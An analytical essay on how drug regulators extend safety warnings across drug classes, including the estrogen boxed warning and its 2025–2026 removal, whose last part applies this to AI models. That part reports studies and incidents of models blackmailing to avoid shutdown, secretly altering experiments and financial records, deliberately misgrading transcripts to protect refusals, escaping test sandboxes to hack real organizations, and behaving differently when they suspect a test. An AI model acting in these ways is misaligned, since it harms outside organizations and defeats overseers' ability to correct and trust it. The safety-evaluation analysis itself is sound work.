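Most of the warnings in the table were disputed, so it can't show how often regulators make mistakes. But in these cases, shared medical use alone was a poor reason to widen a warning. The NSAID and antidepressant warnings held up at least in part, but regulators also had trial data on several of the drugs in each group. They had no such data for the suicidality warning on GLP-1 drugs.

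A shared target held up better as a reason to widen a warning. In its clearest failures, regulators were right that the drugs acted on the same receptor, but they paid too little attention to what else patients using combination inhalers were taking, compared with those on salmeterol alone, and to how much vaginal estrogen reached the rest of the body, compared with the tablets.

Lack of data was a reasonable ground for a temporary warning, but the warning tended to stay in place when nobody was required to collect the data. The FDA ordered trials of the combination inhalers but never ordered comparable trials of vaginal estrogen.

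### Does the mechanism predict which drugs share a harm?

According to a common rule, a harm extends to related drugs if it comes from the mechanism that makes them work, but not if it is idiosyncratic. Cancer drugs that block VEGF, a protein that makes blood vessels grow, are a good test of the first half of this rule because they can share little besides a target. Bevacizumab is an antibody that binds VEGF, while sunitinib is a small molecule that blocks the protein's receptors. Yet *Drug-induced adverse events in modern pharmacotherapy* lists high blood pressure, bleeding and poor wound healing for the whole group. Blood vessels need VEGF to relax and repair themselves, so blocking it in either way should raise blood pressure. A regulator would therefore have had no good reason to separate these drugs by structure.

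The other half of the rule, that off-target harms stay with one drug, is less reliable because these harms can also extend to many drugs. Terfenadine and cisapride had different uses and intended targets but blocked the same heart channel. *In silico toxicology* gives a similar example from the liver, where drugs that block the pump that moves bile salts out of cells often cause bile to build up. For such harms, the useful class is the drugs that act on the same unintended protein.

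Some harms come from the chemistry of the molecule. *On-target and off-target-based toxicologic effects* (2013) treats these as a separate category, and Guengerich also distinguishes harms that arise when the body converts a drug into a reactive compound, in *Mechanisms of Drug Toxicity and Relevance to Pharmaceutical Development*. For these harms, a shared structure is the best guide to whether a related drug carries the same risk, though an imperfect one. Winnenburg and colleagues quote the label of the antibiotic minocycline, which warns that drugs of the tetracycline class may permanently discolour developing teeth. Tetracyclines bind calcium, which explains why they settle in teeth. But doxycycline, another tetracycline, binds calcium less readily, and a small study of children who had taken doxycycline found no staining.

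Regulators were apparently right not to extend the liver warnings on troglitazone and trovafloxacin to related drugs, but those drugs' own safety records were a better reason than the idiosyncratic nature of the harm. *Current Concepts of Mechanisms in Drug-Induced Hepatotoxicity* reports that a drug that causes idiosyncratic liver injury usually leads to acute liver failure in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients, but that more than 1,000 drugs and herbal products have been linked to such injury. With so many drugs involved, a related drug may well injure the liver for reasons unrelated to the first drug.

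A plausible mechanism can also mislead. The European decision to restrict only the coxibs in 2005 fits the COX-2 theory, but applying that theory consistently would have meant restricting diclofenac too. The mistake was to rely on the group's name instead of measured selectivity. With fluoroquinolones, the collagen theory may have made seriously confounded studies of the aorta easier to believe.

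Regulators have also had to decide without knowing the mechanism. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* points out that this makes it harder to exclude any one drug in a class. The FDA's suicidality warnings on antidepressants and antiepileptics fit that reasoning, but its amputation warning on canagliflozin alone does not. The difference is defensible because the suicidality signal came from trials of many drugs and the amputation signal from trials of one. Good data on several drugs in a class can therefore justify a class warning even when the mechanism is unknown. A known mechanism is a weaker ground without such data, unless the harm follows almost directly from what the drug does, as ketoacidosis does.

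Much of the literature on class effects concerns benefits, because companies want credit for what older drugs have achieved. In *Class effects and evidence‐based medicine*, Furberg (2000) gives the example of ACE inhibitors, drugs for high blood pressure and heart failure that share a target but differ in potency, how long they last and how the body removes them. He calls "class effect" a term of convenience and concludes that doctors should regard untested members of a class as unproven.

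McAlister, Laupacis and colleagues (1999), in a guide for readers of medical research, ranked the evidence for comparing drugs within a class. The best evidence comes from trials that randomly assign patients to one drug or the other and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Separate placebo-controlled trials of each drug are less reliable, and comparisons without random assignment rank lowest. Of the disputes in the table, only the one over NSAIDs produced large trials of the best kind.

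Furberg's scepticism means not assuming that an untested ACE inhibitor has its relatives' benefits, but it can also lead regulators to assume that an untested NSAID causes heart attacks as its relatives do. Both rules put the burden of proof on the company, which is reasonable only if the harm is common enough for a trial to detect.

### How consistent labels are within a class

Panagiotou and colleagues chose their 176 drugs by starting from 20 of the best-sellers of 2008, each from a different class, ten with a boxed warning and ten without. Pharmacy Times' *Study Reveals Inconsistencies in Black Box Warnings* reports that the median delay between a boxed warning on one drug and a boxed warning on a relative was 66 months, with a range of two months to 14 years.

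Seven of the 176 drugs had left the market for safety reasons, and the reason became a boxed warning on other members of the class in only two cases. The other five cases were not necessarily failures, because a harm that forces a drug off the market may be specific to that drug. Panagiotou and colleagues accept that the evidence, or how the body handles each drug, may justify some differences between labels. Counting the errors would require checking each missing warning against later evidence about the drug that lacked it.

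Bindel and Seifert view classes more favourably. They conclude that drugs with the same mechanism tend to have similar boxed warnings, so a drug's class makes its harms somewhat predictable. They sorted the boxed warnings on their 626 drugs, as of December 2025, into 22 categories. Many drugs fell into more than one category, so there were 1,016 entries. Harms to the heart and circulation were the most common, with 165 entries, followed by allergic and other immune reactions, with 106.

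But they included only drugs with a boxed warning, which leaves out any relative without one. The labels are also poor evidence of whether the drugs share a harm. If the FDA puts the same text on every member of a class because it assumes they do, the labels will match even if the assumption is wrong.

Bindel and Seifert want labels to state whether a harm is a class effect. Leung, Bhutani and colleagues (2025) complain in *FDA Boxed Warnings* that class labelling has put boxed warnings on skin treatments without good evidence, and ask whether labels should give the level of evidence. A doctor could then see whether a warning came from a trial of the drug itself. Estrogen labels already explained this, but that didn't prevent a long dispute over the warning's scope.

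### One oral product and every form of estrogen

Women's ovaries make little estrogen after menopause. Replacing it relieves hot flushes and vaginal dryness and slows bone loss. Estrogen also makes the lining of the uterus grow, which can lead to cancer, so women with a uterus who take it in a form that reaches the whole body also need a progestogen, a second hormone that protects the lining. Women can take estrogen as a tablet, absorb it from a skin patch, or apply a small dose in the vagina.

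The warning came from the Women's Health Initiative, a group of large US government-funded studies. One trial randomly assigned 16,608 women, average age 63, to placebo or a daily tablet of conjugated estrogens and medroxyprogesterone, a progestogen. Investigators stopped it in July 2002, after about five years. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, the tablet caused about seven extra heart attacks or coronary deaths, eight extra strokes, eight extra clots in the lungs and eight extra invasive breast cancers, but prevented five hip fractures. In a companion study of women aged 65 or over, dementia was twice as common among those taking the hormones (hazard ratio 2.05, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 3.48).

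In January 2003 the FDA announced a boxed warning for all estrogen products. According to the labels, the trial had not studied other doses, combinations or forms, but "in the absence of comparable data, these risks should be assumed to be similar". The agency used much the same argument for NSAIDs two years later.

The next trial cast doubt on that assumption. It tested the same estrogen without a progestogen in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. Strokes increased by 39%, but neither heart disease (hazard ratio 0.91, 0.75 to 1.12) nor breast cancer (0.77, 0.59 to 1.01) clearly increased.

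How a drug is taken also matters. Estrogen from a tablet passes through the liver before it reaches the rest of the body, and there it increases the production of clotting proteins. Estrogen from a patch largely avoids this. In a French study, the odds of a clot in the veins were 4.2 times as high in women taking oral estrogen as in women taking none, but no higher in those using patches (odds ratio 0.9, 0.4 to 2.1).

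The assumption was weakest for low-dose vaginal products. A woman who uses a 10-microgram vaginal tablet of estradiol, the main natural estrogen, twice a week gets 20 micrograms a week, while one who swallows a common 1 mg tablet every day gets 350 times as much. Vaginal tablets of this strength usually leave blood estrogen levels within the normal range for women after menopause, so there is little reason to expect harm to the heart or breasts.

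Crandall and colleagues (2018) compared users and non-users of vaginal estrogen among more than 45,000 women in the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative. Among women with a uterus, users had no significant increase in strokes, clots or breast cancer. They also had fewer deaths, probably not because of the estrogen, so they may have been healthier to begin with. An observational study is weaker evidence than a trial, but the low dose makes the lack of a significant increase in harm easier to believe. The FDA held a workshop on vaginal estrogen labels in 2015 and kept the boxed warning for another decade.

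### How the FDA removed the warning

On 10 November 2025, the FDA (2025) asked companies to remove the statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warnings on menopausal hormones. After 29 companies proposed changes, the FDA (2026) approved the first six new labels on 12 February. Products that deliver estrogen alone throughout the body keep a boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining, according to Pharmacy Times (2026). Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) reports that vaginal products will have a shorter safety section focused on information relevant to local use.

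The agency gave two main reasons. It said randomized studies show fewer deaths and fractures in women who start hormones within ten years of menopause, generally before age 60. It also argued that fear was keeping women from treatment. Only about 2 million American women aged 46 to 65 received a prescription in 2020, when about 41 million were aged 45 to 64. Patient Care Online (2025) quoted Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, as blaming "a medical dogma rooted in a distortion of risk".

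The claim about deaths has some support. When researchers pooled the two Women's Health Initiative trials, women in their fifties had 31% fewer deaths during treatment (95% confidence interval 6% to 49%). Patient Care Online reports that the FDA also cited reductions of up to 50% in cardiovascular disease and 35% in Alzheimer's disease, but the combined tablet did not show such a benefit for the heart. Its hazard ratio for coronary disease among women in their fifties was 1.34 (0.82 to 2.19). The prescription figures also overstate the unmet need, since many women have mild symptoms or none.

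Removing these statements from vaginal products was overdue. The case for removing them is much less clear for the hormone combination that was harmful in the original trial, especially in women who start it after 60. The first six labels included products from all four categories of menopausal hormones, and the FDA removed the same three statements from the box in each. The agency had once given all estrogen products the same warning despite their differences, and it now removed that warning with too little regard for those differences. The change is easier to defend for younger women, and Pharmaceutical Executive notes that some labels still warn about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer outside the box. The American Society of Clinical Oncology, quoted by Consultant360, cautioned that women who have had breast cancer should still not take hormones that act throughout the body.

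Critics also objected to the process. *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that the agency followed the recommendation of a panel it had convened in July. The panel was not one of the FDA's standing advisory committees, which have formal rules on conflicts of interest and usually vote in public. Critics complained that most panellists already favoured wider use of hormones. *FDA Removes Most of the Boxed Warning for Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2026) puts "expert panel" in quotation marks.

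Researchers had proposed a better procedure years earlier, after the FDA lifted the heart attack warning on rosiglitazone but refused to lift a psychiatric warning on varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. They wanted the agency to hold a public hearing and publish its rationale whenever it removes a boxed warning, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. For menopausal hormones, such a rationale could have set out the evidence on tablets, patches and vaginal products separately.

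## Applying the record to failures of AI models

Companies that build AI models face a question much like the one about drug B. Here, a model is a trained program of the kind behind chatbots, and an agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task on a computer. If model A deceives its users in a test, should confidence fall in model B, which comes from another developer, has not changed, and has never shown the fault?

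How much model A's failure should lower confidence in model B depends on where that confidence came from. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If B's safety case assumes that ordinary safety training prevents deception, and A deceived despite such training, then A's failure is evidence against the assumption. If B's safety case relies on good tests of B for deception, A's failure should lower confidence in B much less.

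### Blackmail in a test of 16 models

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test. The model, which nobody had told to do harm, was working as an email agent at a fictional company when it found messages showing that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. According to The Decoder, it drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless the manager called off the shutdown.

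Anthropic then ran scenarios of this kind on 16 models from several developers, and the fault was not limited to Claude. According to Fortune (2025), the blackmail rate was 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

It is less clear how similar the models were. Fortune calls 79% the lowest rate, but Anthropic's chart, which the programmer Willison reproduces, shows only five of the 16 models. Anthropic made the weaker general claim that models from every developer misbehaved in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

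Many people objected that the scenes were artificial, and Anthropic itself called a more extreme one, in which a model could let an executive die, "extremely contrived". Such a test is a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office, but it can show whether the model is capable of doing so, much as a thorough QT study tests a drug at a dose that few patients will ever reach.

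A model may also recognize that it is being tested. In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was a test. A low rate may therefore mean only that the scenario was unconvincing.

### Newer models and other failures

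*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against blackmail in the original tests, and looks for other failures in 14 newer models. In one scenario, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory has objected to an experiment and lost the argument. In another, the founder of a company that is closing down wants help with records that show a suspicious payment to himself. The table gives the results for the 12 models tested in both scenarios, with 20 runs per model in each.

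| Model | Secretly changed the experiment | Interfered openly without permission | Altered the financial records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
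| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Every model in the table sometimes interfered with the experiment, but Gemini 3.1 Pro made nearly all the secret changes. Saying "AI models sabotage experiments" would be true of them all but would hide this difference, just as the class wording on statin labels hid cerivastatin's much greater risk of muscle damage.

The models' ranking also depends on which failure is measured. Grok 4.3 rarely interfered with the experiment but altered the records in 19 of 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 interfered in 11 and never altered the records. A useful warning would have to specify both the model and the failure.

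The zeros are weak evidence of safety. A model that made no secret changes in 20 runs could make them in as many as about 15% of runs, by the rule of thumb from the antidepressant hearing. Lynch and colleagues also refined the laboratory scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They caution that a low rate for another model may mean only that they did not find the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

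### Break-ins during security tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into the platform.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own security test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, which came from the contractor Irregular, was online by mistake.

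The six runs involved three models, which responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledged in its written reasoning that they were real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic thought these results were consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned that the models had faced different scenarios and that this was not a controlled comparison.

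Models from Meta and OpenAI had also compromised outside organizations in Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In September, Google confirmed a press report that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a May test by the same contractor (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*).

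The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had an incident of its own in late July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, including attempts to deceive them. The institute has found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions across its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 across its 35 runs.

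Counting actions exaggerates the gap, because most of the 17 belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions occurred in one run, while Mythos 5's were spread over nine. If the two models were equally prone to this and the runs were independent, Mythos 5 would account for nine or more of the ten runs about one time in 60. That suggests a real difference between the models, but the runs were not fully independent, since some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

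The other five models took no such action, but they had only 44 runs in total, or about nine each. Nine runs without the action can rule out only rates above roughly 30%, so these results are weak evidence that the models are safe.

### The models or the test arrangements?

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the later disclosures to a single scenario whose fictional target had the same name as a real website. If so, one mistake exposed several developers' models to the same real target, and the developers' disclosures are not independent findings about their models. Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and EDRM (2026) classifies Meta's case the same way.

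Anthropic and Irregular's explanation is largely right about how the models reached real systems, even though Anthropic had an interest in blaming the arrangements and Irregular had an interest in treating several disclosures as one. But it does not fully explain what the models did there. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after writing that the target was real, and a mistake about internet access does not excuse that.

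The setup of the British tests also contributed to the agents' misbehavior. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and some task instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. The best way to separate the effect of the setup from that of the models is to compare models under the same conditions, as with antibiotics and aortic damage. Irregular could help by publishing how often each model ran its faulty scenario and how often each broke out of it.

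It has published only a pooled rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's six runs amount to a rate of about 1 in 23,500, and the institute's ten to about 1 in 12. The nearly 2,000-fold difference between Anthropic's rate and the institute's is probably due much more to the tests than to the models.

Counts of incidents are even harder to interpret, for reasons familiar from drug safety reports. A developer with no reported incidents may not have looked for any, or may not have disclosed what it found. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had made an announcement, and the two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Google had seen no need to make its case public, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

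Duplicate entries add to the confusion. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor of AI incidents based on news coverage. Its August entry, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), covers the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases. A September entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), appears to log the Anthropic intrusions again.

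When only OpenAI and Anthropic had made disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein argued that two were not enough to establish an industry pattern. It was right, and the later disclosures add less evidence than their number suggests. Negative findings would also help show whether a pattern exists. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

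### Why two models might share a fault

AI models may share a developer, a starting point for training, much of their training data, or simply a similar level of ability, rather than the target or chemical structure that related drugs share.

Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models in their 2025 paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Sharing a developer or a design made errors more alike, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither.

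So B's different developer offers less reassurance than it seems to, particularly if A and B are both leading models. But these were wrong answers to test questions, and two models could make the same mistakes on a test yet differ completely in whether they would blackmail someone.

Alex Cloud and colleagues found a more specific route in *Subliminal Learning*, also from 2025. They gave one model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the preference, although the numbers never referred to owls. Harmful tendencies could pass between models in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models, the partly trained models from which developers make finished ones.

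A common base is therefore a good reason to suspect a common fault, at least if one model was trained on the other's output. Outsiders may find it hard to check whether two models share a base, because products with different names can have the same one and developers do not always reveal what they trained a model on.

The developer can matter too. Lynch and colleagues had models grade transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct grade was "non-compliant", but the graders learned that this grade would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Five Claude models gave the wrong grade in 62% to 86% of cases, while four models from other developers did in 1% to 14%. When the researchers reversed which grade would be penalized, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%, so misreading the transcripts doesn't explain most of its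 errors.

That looks like a class effect among Claude models. But the transcripts concerned surveillance and the welfare of AI systems, on which Claude models often take a moral stand. Graders from another developer might skew their answers on other topics. Having the same developer also did not predict whether models made secret changes in the laboratory scenario, where Gemini 3.1 Pro made 11 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made none.

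### Restricting a use and testing the relatives

The warning on long-acting asthma drugs was best limited to a particular way of using them, which was without a steroid. The break-ins may likewise call for a restriction on how models are run. The models involved ran without the filters that developers add to their public versions, and Anthropic says those filters would have blocked what its models did. A restriction on running capable agents with open internet access, no filters and no live monitoring would apply to every model, whether or not it had misbehaved.

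The testers have chosen precautions that don't require them to decide which models share the fault. The British institute is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring to its tests, and Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a better way to contain them. But Irregular considers some internet access critical for realistic tests, and an unrealistic test may miss a danger that later reaches the public.

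When the fault is in the model itself, a standard test is better than an argument about whether B resembles A. The hERG test removed the need to argue over which antihistamines might disturb the heart. Similarly, anyone with access to B can run the scenario in which A failed. The test should include a model known to fail, as a QT study includes moxifloxacin, because B's passing means little if the scenario doesn't make any model fail.

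Even that check is imperfect. A scenario that triggers the failure in an old model may be easy for a new one to recognize as a test, or developers may have trained the new model on similar scenarios. In either case, the absence of a failure would be no more informative than a rat study of orforglipron, which does not act on rats.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that AI models can be tested much faster than drugs. The asthma inhaler trials took years, but Irregular typically completes a round of testing, with at least thousands of simulations, in 48 to 72 hours. If a three-day test could have settled whether B needed a warning in the invented drug example, wrongly leaving B without one would have caused about two deaths instead of 250 a year. Such fast testing greatly reduces the need to guess about B and makes it much harder to justify leaving it untested.

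Quick tests work best for fairly common faults that someone has already thought of. If B misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Running these is far easier than recruiting 30,000 patients, but someone also has to find the one bad run in the logs. Irregular says its incidents usually came late in a simulation, often after hundreds of steps, when the logs were already full of permitted attacks.

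AI models also change much faster than drugs. Simvastatin is the same molecule it was in the 1990s, so evidence about it accumulates. Developers replace models within months, and a successor may be better or worse. In the laboratory scenario, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 interfered with the experiment in 8, 13, 2 and 5 of 20 runs, respectively. A warning based on 4.6 would have overstated the problem in 4.7, and it would have been premature to clear the whole family based on 4.7.

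Medicine has no good parallel to a model recognizing a test, since a patient's arteries do not behave differently because a trial is under way. In 12 of its 20 laboratory runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It made secret changes in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is too small to mean much, but it is in the opposite direction from the 2025 result for Claude Opus 4. Researchers therefore can't adjust a measured failure rate upwards on the assumption that a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

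No regulator issues class labels for AI models, so when a model fails, nobody has the job of deciding whether the documentation for related models should mention the failure.

### Europe's rule on similar models

The nearest official rule extends reassurance, rather than a warning, from one model to another. It is in the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025). According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. They may skip this if they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The evidence for similarity includes comparable scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

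Models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" can also be exempt from publishing summaries of their safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The exemption makes sense for a minor update, where a full outside evaluation would mostly repeat the last one.

Excusing a model from outside evaluation because another model passed is riskier when the two merely have similar benchmark scores. Most benchmarks measure what a model can do, while the failures in these tests concerned how models used abilities that many of them share. Furberg's advice on blood pressure drugs, to regard the untested members of a class as unproven, would be a better default. If the first model later fails, the second loses the evidence that excused it, so its developer should have it evaluated in its own right.
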